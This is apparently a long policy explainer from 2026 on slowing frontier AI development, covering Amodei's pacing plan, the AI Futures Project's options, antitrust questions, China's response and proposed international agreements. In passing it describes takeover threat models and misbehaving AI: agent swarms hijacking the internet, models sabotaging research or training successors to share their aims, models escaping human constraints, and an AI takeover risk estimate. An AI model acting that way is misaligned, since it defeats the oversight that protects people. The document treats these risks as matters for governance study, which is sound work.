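*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said companies and governments might therefore need "the option to buy time", but that nobody had the tools to do so. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune called its wording careful and slightly vague.

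The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, as did Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped shape the letter's language. What the letter calls "intense competitive pressure" had kept the companies from slowing down on their own. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows alone loses business to the others and does little to reduce the danger, since the others carry on.

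By September some of the signatories wanted more than tools. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Amodei proposed a slowdown, citing the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

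Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not deceive or attack anyone in a coherent way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more for this work before models reach critical levels of capability, it could greatly reduce the risk.

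He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
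3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators make the other steps possible, because a company has little reason to slow down based on a promise it cannot check. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

In November Amodei turned the plan into principles for an American law. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The developer of a much more capable model would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. To control the pace of frontier development, Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain capability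 thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

This is much stricter than anything now in force in the United States. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it, but only through a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), states could still pass stronger laws in most areas, and a company that followed the federal law could still be sued for harm.

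Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that companies can build AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

### Why the plan includes export controls

Amodei agrees with the opponents of regulation that losing the lead to China would be very harmful. But unlike them, he thinks the harm from AI itself could be just as grave, and that Washington can slow its own companies without losing the lead if it slows China's too. In the September essay, he asked the government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants a crackdown on distillation, and in November he backed three bills on chips. Anthropic had already argued, in an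 essay about the state of the competition in 2028, that America mainly needed to avoid squandering its advantage.

Export controls let the leading country slow down at home for longer before its rival catches up. The time the rival needs is the lead divided by the difference between the two countries' speeds. If both start at the same speed and only the leader slows down, by half, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months. It lasts 32 months if export controls also cut the rival's speed by a quarter. If the controls cut it by half, the rival never catches up.

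An American slowdown could also slow China directly. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues this in *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the employees' letter. Chinese developers distil American models and use methods that Americans discovered, so they would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. The group guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped altogether.

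Slowing down could also help protect the American lead from theft. American companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign intelligence service out of their systems, so if they race to build a far more powerful model, China may steal it soon afterwards and erase that lead. A country that improved its security while slowing down might therefore be further ahead when such models arrived. This depends on companies using the time for security, since slowing down with the same weak defences would help much less.

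The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. That would work only if the US government noticed in time, which would be hard if a Chinese company kept its best model for internal use.

### Four ways to slow American companies

Amodei's principles do not specify how a government would measure and limit the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project had offered four options in August, which it described as tentative.

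The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve existing models to customers, which would leave none for training. Auditors could check this fairly easily. Companies might still stockpile data for later training, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under limits.

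A less drastic rule would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. If it had a million chips, at most 50,000 would remain for making its models more capable. It would keep earning money from the 700,000 that served customers. But it could not train on those customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI, since either would let compute counted as serving customers contribute to model development.

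The safety share raises a harder problem, because much research serves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more than a regulator about what its research is for. The group would make companies publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used its safety share to build better models would then be paying for research that its competitors could use. Those competitors would include Chinese companies, which is one reason to exempt code that reveals how a frontier model works. Researchers who had to publish too much might also avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the rules worked.

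Another option is to require companies to do AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when it is fast. If capability doubles every year, a nine-month-old model has about 60 per cent of the capability of the newest one, but if it doubles every three months, the older model has only an eighth. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could easily accept the rule, because they would expect it to hardly matter. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

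Under this rule, the public would usually get a new model before its developer's researchers could work with it. That would give society more time to adapt, but a Chinese developer with access to the public version could use it for research months before the American company that made it could. Amodei's waiting period would create the same problem for a shorter time. Either rule would need restrictions on who may use the newest models for AI research, and those would be difficult to enforce.

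The most ambitious option is to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a maximum. A company could then move faster by becoming safer, for example by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow, or by withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving.

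In August the group considered this the ideal system if the government could run it well, but by December it preferred limits on the compute used for AI research, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier”, Part 2*. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile official could press them for high ones. A rule that reserves 70 per cent of compute for customers is harder to use against a single company, which matters after the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic.

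### An example of a risk limit

To show what a limit on risk might mean, the AI Futures Project imagined a period of very rapid progress that starts when AI can do all of a company's programming and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. The project thinks that with a risk limit, the United States could cut that chance to about 40 per cent and still stay ahead of China.

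The group assumes three frontier companies and arrives at a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month on each company's risk of causing a takeover. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. The chance of getting through all of them without a takeover is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58 per cent, so the total risk is about 42 per cent. At full speed, each company's risk is about 2.5 per cent a month.

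The calculation assumes a period of 18 months, but companies that slowed down would take longer. If they took 30 months, a risk of 1 per cent a month at each company would bring the total to about 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, each company would have to stay just below 0.6 per cent a month. A monthly limit therefore caps the total risk only if someone also limits the number of months.

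These numbers are judgements that the group chose "for the sake of example", and it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Engineers can estimate how often aircraft parts fail by testing them, but there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate. The group calls the limit enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The example is more useful for showing what a regulator would have to estimate than for predicting what would happen.

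### What Anthropic has done so far

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model suggests that the delay to Anthropic's training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can improve the methods they will use in the run while it waits, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

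By the same model, the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide ranges and depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

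Lifland nevertheless welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise this kind of pacing. If the wait does Anthropic little harm, a legislator can more easily ask other companies to do the same. Neither measure would gain anything near the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. That would require many companies to take part, much longer waits or a law.

### Why companies may need antitrust relief

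American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers with fewer or worse products than competition would. A company may decide by itself to improve its products more slowly, and it may obey a law that requires every company to do so. But if the main rivals privately agree to slow down, their customers can argue that the agreement has left them paying for worse products.

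Customers made that argument within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and asked to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies largely reached the agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay. The subscribers also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

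The subscribers complain that the companies chose "collective restraint" over "individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. A court will have to decide whether executives who publicly endorse an essay have agreed to anything. Even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about the detailed talks that real coordination would require, such as talks about how much compute each company may use for research.

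Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin safety work. Both can be right, since a company can improve its own monitoring without talking to anyone but would need an exemption to safely negotiate a joint speed limit. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

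The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop their products could easily start discussing prices or how to keep out new competitors. If the government set the limits itself, as in most of the AI Futures Project's proposals, the companies would not need to negotiate them with one another. But Congress would probably have to act first, and the administration might be able to issue a waiver sooner.

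### Beijing's reply

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan also presents a Chinese commerce ministry remark about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to Amodei, but the ministry made it three days before the essay appeared, in response to accusations of distillation, as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows.

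The charge of containment is largely accurate. Amodei wrote that his measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to compute.

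Amodei could answer that rivals often cooperate against a shared danger without helping each other compete. A Chinese company could lose control of its agents as easily as OpenAI did. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while the chip controls remained in place.

Each side would give up very little by setting up a hotline, however, and a great deal by slowing down. Amodei wants the United States to pursue talks while "holding the line on export controls", so he does not offer China more chips in return for restraint. Chinese leaders would have to slow down while behind and accept staying behind. They may also fail to see an American slowdown as a concession. Chinese experts argue in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that Americans who want to slow AI and those who oppose a moratorium share the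 aim of containing China. The controls could therefore protect the American lead during a slowdown at home but make it harder to persuade China to slow down too.

### Whether the plan serves the leading companies

Critics also often accuse the leading companies of wanting rules that keep them ahead. If every developer slows down by the same amount, the leaders stay in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. According to Willison, Anthropic has said it never advocated banning open-weight models.

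Trump was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason. He wondered why executives would ask for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules could protect the leading companies or hurt them, depending on the details. Rules with high fixed costs would favour large companies, whereas a limit on compute for research would mostly restrict them. A government with the power to block models would probably use it on Anthropic sooner than on a smaller competitor, because Anthropic is usually among the first to reach a new level of capability. Anthropic would profit most directly from tighter limits on Chinese competitors, since their cheap models take some of its customers.

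Self-interest is a good reason to check Amodei's claims, but it does not make them false. Karpf raises a more practical objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators invited in by a company have no such power. Amodei's November principles would partly meet this objection by making the evaluators compulsory and letting the government block a model, but the objection still applies until Congress passes such a law.

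### Whether a year is enough

Some of Amodei's critics fear that his plan would slow AI far too little. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence. The American lead is much shorter than the many years he thinks are needed, and the AI Futures Project estimates that slowing down at home can gain at most a year or so. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

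The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is. If alignment mostly requires careful engineering on existing models, as Amodei believes, another year of work could remove much of the danger. If it requires discoveries that nobody has made, a year may produce little beyond better monitoring. The group does not regard pacing at home as sufficient, because its own example still leaves an appalling 40 per cent chance of losing control permanently. It supports domestic pacing anyway, because pacing would reduce the risk and the United States could later extend rules that work to other countries.

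A year of delay is also more valuable late in a period of rapid progress, when the dangers are greater and researchers have more capable AI to help them. A fixed limit on compute causes most of its delay early, when models are weaker. But a government that waits for the perfect moment may miss it, and without practice it may do a poor job of slowing its companies. The group would begin aggressive pacing roughly when AI can replace a company's human programmers, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing sooner, but all of them want the government to try a moderate version now.

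## The case for an agreement between rivals, and doubts that they are racing

If slowing down at home gains the United States a year or so at most, anyone who wants more time needs China to slow down too. Some people think both countries would be better off agreeing to slow down than racing, even if each cares only about its own security. Others doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all. Both groups reject the usual debate about American rules, which is over how many safety measures the country can adopt before China catches up.

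### Why winning the race might not help

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. For the sake of argument, they accept these people's assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

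One danger of a race is war, because a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the leading country's data centres before its AI project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Secrecy would offer the leader little protection, because satellites can see data centres as large as the project would need. If the trailing government's spies could steal the results, it would have less reason to attack, but the leader would lose its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

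The leader could also lose control of what it built. It would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But AI that improves suddenly is also the hardest to control, because safety methods that work on one model may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find new methods.

Finally, a system that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat opponents at home. The few people in charge of it would have more power than Congress or the courts could check. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt it would remain one after such a secret and hurried project.

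The argument works best against people who believe that superintelligence would decide the balance of power. It has much less force against someone who wants only a general lead in technology, or who, like Trump, calls the existential threat a hoax. It also doesn't show that a country should hold back alone. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but that if they don't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which they consider just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead. An agreement could reverse that decision if inspections cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent.

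### What two proposed agreements would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose something close to a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a new model with as much computation as DeepSeek R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The halt might last for decades.

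Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking AI chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first, and other countries might eventually act to disrupt its project.

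The agreement would also forbid some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They make an exception because the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. Officials would enforce the research ban partly by interviewing the people with the skills to break it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

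The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026 as a scenario that runs to 2040, would let AI keep improving. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies would train their models there, under a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the two countries would hold AI at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

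Under Plan A, each government would still regulate its own companies, but the companies would have to publish their research so that others could see what they were doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

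If the deal collapsed, the race could resume even faster than before, because both countries would have kept making chips. Plan A would therefore make new data centres easy for the other side to disable, by fitting remote kill switches or building them in third countries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without starting a world war. It is hard to picture either government accepting this. The project itself puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.

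### Why an agreement could buy more time

If the United States stops alone, the delay lasts until a Chinese company catches up using all its chips. Scher and colleagues put that at around six months, and the AI Futures Project later guessed a year. If China also stops but nobody else does, the delay lasts until a developer in a third country catches up, which Scher and colleagues think would take a couple of years. If every country with many chips takes part, the delay lasts until somebody succeeds in secret with chips that inspectors missed. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a government hiding the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

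The case for an agreement depends heavily on that last estimate, which is also the least certain. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the project's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. A much more efficient way of training AI could also make 1.5 per cent of the chips enough. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that if Chinese and American officials watched each other's laboratories closely, both governments would learn of such a method and could each use it secretly.

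Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections need not be perfect, because a government that thinks superintelligence could destroy it has little reason to cheat unless it suspects the other side is cheating. But this holds only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat, because it would then be the only government with the technology.

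Inspectors may also learn military secrets, a common reason for arms control to fail. Katzke and Futerman think governments could largely avoid this by keeping military AI out of the data centres used for frontier training. They do not expect a treaty covering all AI to work, because armies and businesses use much the same systems.

An agreement will probably become harder to verify the longer governments wait. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, points out that there will be far more chips to find and that China will make more of its own. The United States could use its intelligence agencies to start a registry of the world's AI chips now, without waiting for China to cooperate. Marsh also wants the government to pay for equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies would resist an agreement less if they could keep serving their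 customers this way.

### A national ban and a mutual one

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law that would do much of what Scher and colleagues want worldwide. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a definition that arguably already covers today's best models. The bill has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its level of support unclear.

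The Act would bind American companies whatever China did. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. If China carried on, the ban would gain the same six months or a year as any other American halt, and after that the most capable AI would be Chinese. The United States would also have less to offer in negotiations if it had already stopped for good.

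Some of the people the Act would restrain have said they would accept a mutual slowdown. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. A month later Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders's office quoted both in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* to support a different bill, which would bind only the United States. Such promises are easy to make while no agreement exists, but they show that an executive can oppose a national ban and still want a mutual one.

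A country can also start alone without committing itself permanently. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Lifland proposes a pause that would lead to talks on either Plan A or the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. Because the pause could end, China would have a reason to negotiate.

### What Beijing has said and agreed to

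None of this can work unless Chinese leaders want an agreement. The strongest sign that they take the danger seriously is Qing Yuan's article *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

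Other official sources have raised the subject. In January, *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In September, the government issued a new version of its AI safety framework. It names loss of control as a risk, according to Nicolas Miailhe, a French expert on AI governance interviewed in Zhang (2026), *Miailhe: If AI Has a 20 Per Cent Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?*.

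But Qing did not call for anyone to slow down. The essay criticises export controls and opposes imposing one model of regulation on every country. It suggests that governments first build trust by working together on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A limit on training frontier models would be among the most sensitive subjects. Some readers also see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

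China's caution may be partly tactical. It is behind, so it would gain from an agreement that held back the leading country, and talk of a shared danger makes American export controls look selfish. However, *Qiushi*'s main readers are Party officials, so it would be a strange place for a bluff aimed at Washington. Plan A also does not require China to be sincere. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese leaders to accept a deal partly because they would prefer an enforced tie to losing, and it designed the inspections for a partner that would cheat if it could.

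That reasoning makes export controls awkward for supporters of an agreement. Marsh notes that a larger American lead gives China more reason to want a deal and the United States less. People at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether the controls help.

Trump and Xi have agreed on very little so far. In Washington in September they agreed to the hotline for AI incidents and to faster work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced that they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

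They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent counted the understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither summit produced a published limit on how either country trains its models.

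The United Nations includes more countries but moves more slowly. According to Qing, the UN's work on AI governance is advancing steadily, but it struggles to coordinate the many other forums, and negotiating a single global standard often takes years. China has also helped found a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The UN is unlikely to produce binding limits that the United States would accept, given Trump's attack on international oversight in September.

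### Whether there is a single race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the evidence does not show China racing to build superintelligence. His argument challenges both people who want to win the race and people who want to stop it, since both tend to assume that China is trying to get there first.

Chan's account of Chinese policy, with its emphasis on cheap models, wide use and robots, supports this view. So does the level of investment, since the largest American companies plan to spend many times as much as Alibaba. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be odd if it were racing.

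The investment gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Some of those companies are also more ambitious than their government. Jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but do not yet think much about superintelligence.

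If superintelligence is not the goal, a country may do best by using AI widely. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this view, and Katzke and Futerman accept part of it. They cite work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on how technologies such as electricity spread. If AI spreads gradually through economies this way, other countries can keep up militarily without having built it first. Such a competition has no finishing line, because a factory in Ohio that cuts its costs with AI does not stop one in Shenzhen from doing the same a year later.

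On this view, rules on how AI is used matter more than tests of frontier models. It would be wrong if AI began to improve itself so fast that followers could not catch up. Past technologies are a poor guide to that possibility, because none of them could do research.

Even if China is not racing now, it could start later. Chinese developers have repeatedly shown that they can follow quickly, and the state can build power stations fast and direct chips to the companies it chooses. Chinese leaders might change their minds after seeing AI automate research, or because American leaders keep telling them that there is a race. Starting late would set China back less if it could copy or steal much of what the country in front had learned.

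But a sprint would be hard to hide, because China would have to gather a very large number of chips in a few places. Marsh suggests that the two countries begin by letting each other verify their large data centres, without yet limiting what they do there. Each government would then have some warning if the other began to sprint. A government that doubts there is a race could accept this too, since it would give up little.

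## What regulation costs AI companies

A rule can cost a company money, take up staff time, delay its products, or stop it from building some products at all. A rule that costs little money can still take a lot of time, but people who argue about regulation often quote a figure for one of these effects as if it covered the rest. Frontier developers have plenty of money, so delay and the loss of scarce researchers' attention hurt them most. A three-person firm may be unable to afford a lawyer. The loss of products that are never built falls mostly on the application layer, meaning the use of AI in products, firms and public services. This loss is the hardest to measure, because nobody keeps accounts for a product that a firm decided not to launch or a hospital decided not to buy.

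### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write Plan A, estimated the cost of AI safety laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal equivalent. Their most expensive requirement is testing whether a model could help cause a mass-casualty event. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models, and Alexander guessed their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He raised the total to $25 million because a large company pays higher salaries.

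Alexander expected the training run for GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent instead. Alexander added another 1 per cent for what safety advocates were likely to ask for next, which he understood to be outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

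By Alexander's count, the United States has ten times as much compute as China, an advantage he thinks is worth one to two years. If a rule raises the cost of each training run by 2 per cent, a company with a fixed budget can afford a run about 2 per cent smaller, which reduces the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. In general, if a tenfold advantage is worth time T, a rule that raises costs by a fraction c shortens the lead by T × log₁₀(1 + c). For a 2 per cent increase, this is between three and six days.

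The same formula applies to heavier regulatory burdens. Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is off by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might accumulate. He also compares safety laws with a proposal to sell advanced chips to China, which the Institute for Progress calculates would cut the American advantage to about twofold.

| Change | Compute advantage left | Lead lost |
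|---|---|---|
| Costs rise by 1 per cent | 9.9-fold | 2 to 3 days |
| Costs rise by 2 per cent | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| Costs rise by 10 per cent | 9.1-fold | 15 to 30 days |
| Costs double (ten rules at 10 per cent each) | 5-fold | 4 to 7 months |
| The chip sales go ahead | 2-fold | 8 to 17 months |

Several of these inputs are guesses. If the training run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the tests alone would add 1 per cent, and the tenfold allowance for complexity and delay would raise that to 10 per cent. The value of tenfold compute is also doubtful, since Chinese models seem to be months behind, less than Alexander's one to two years. This hardly affects the conclusion, because if the whole lead comes from tenfold compute, a 2 per cent cost uses up just under 1 per cent of the lead, however long it is.

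The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest then under consideration. It assumed that each model would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second, and that compliance would require five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months. Compliance came to 1.34 per cent of the investment for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, but 0.07 per cent for one trained with 10²⁶, because investment grows much faster than compliance costs.

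These percentages look small partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as a cost of a single model, although a company can reuse them. For GPT-4, it estimated compliance at about €1 million and total investment at €457 million, of which €41 million was labour. Compliance would still be only about 2.5 per cent of the labour cost.

The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, and Alexander says he wants AI safety laws. Both estimates also depend on what the law requires. They cover testing, documentation and audits, but not a law as strict as the one Amodei has since proposed.

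### Delaying a release and delaying development

The 30-day voluntary access period in Trump's June order is a quarter of a four-month lead and about 12 per cent of an eight-month one. By that measure, it would use up many times more of the lead than everything in Alexander's calculation. The 90 days in Washington Technology's account of the earlier drafts would use up 37 to 74 per cent of the lead.

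These percentages apply only if the company has to stop work on its next model while it waits, which the order does not require. But a delayed release still slows development slightly, because it postpones revenue that could buy chips. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, and the developer would spend all of it on a $25 billion training run. A 30-day wait would cut the run's budget by 2 per cent. By Alexander's conversion, this shortens the lead by three to six days, or less if investors will lend the missing money.

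The public may wait longer than 30 days for a model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the government's window comes before the company shares the model with trusted partners, and that a general release usually follows the partner phase. A company that runs the two phases one after the other could lose several more weeks of sales, and it would learn later how customers use the model and where the model fails.

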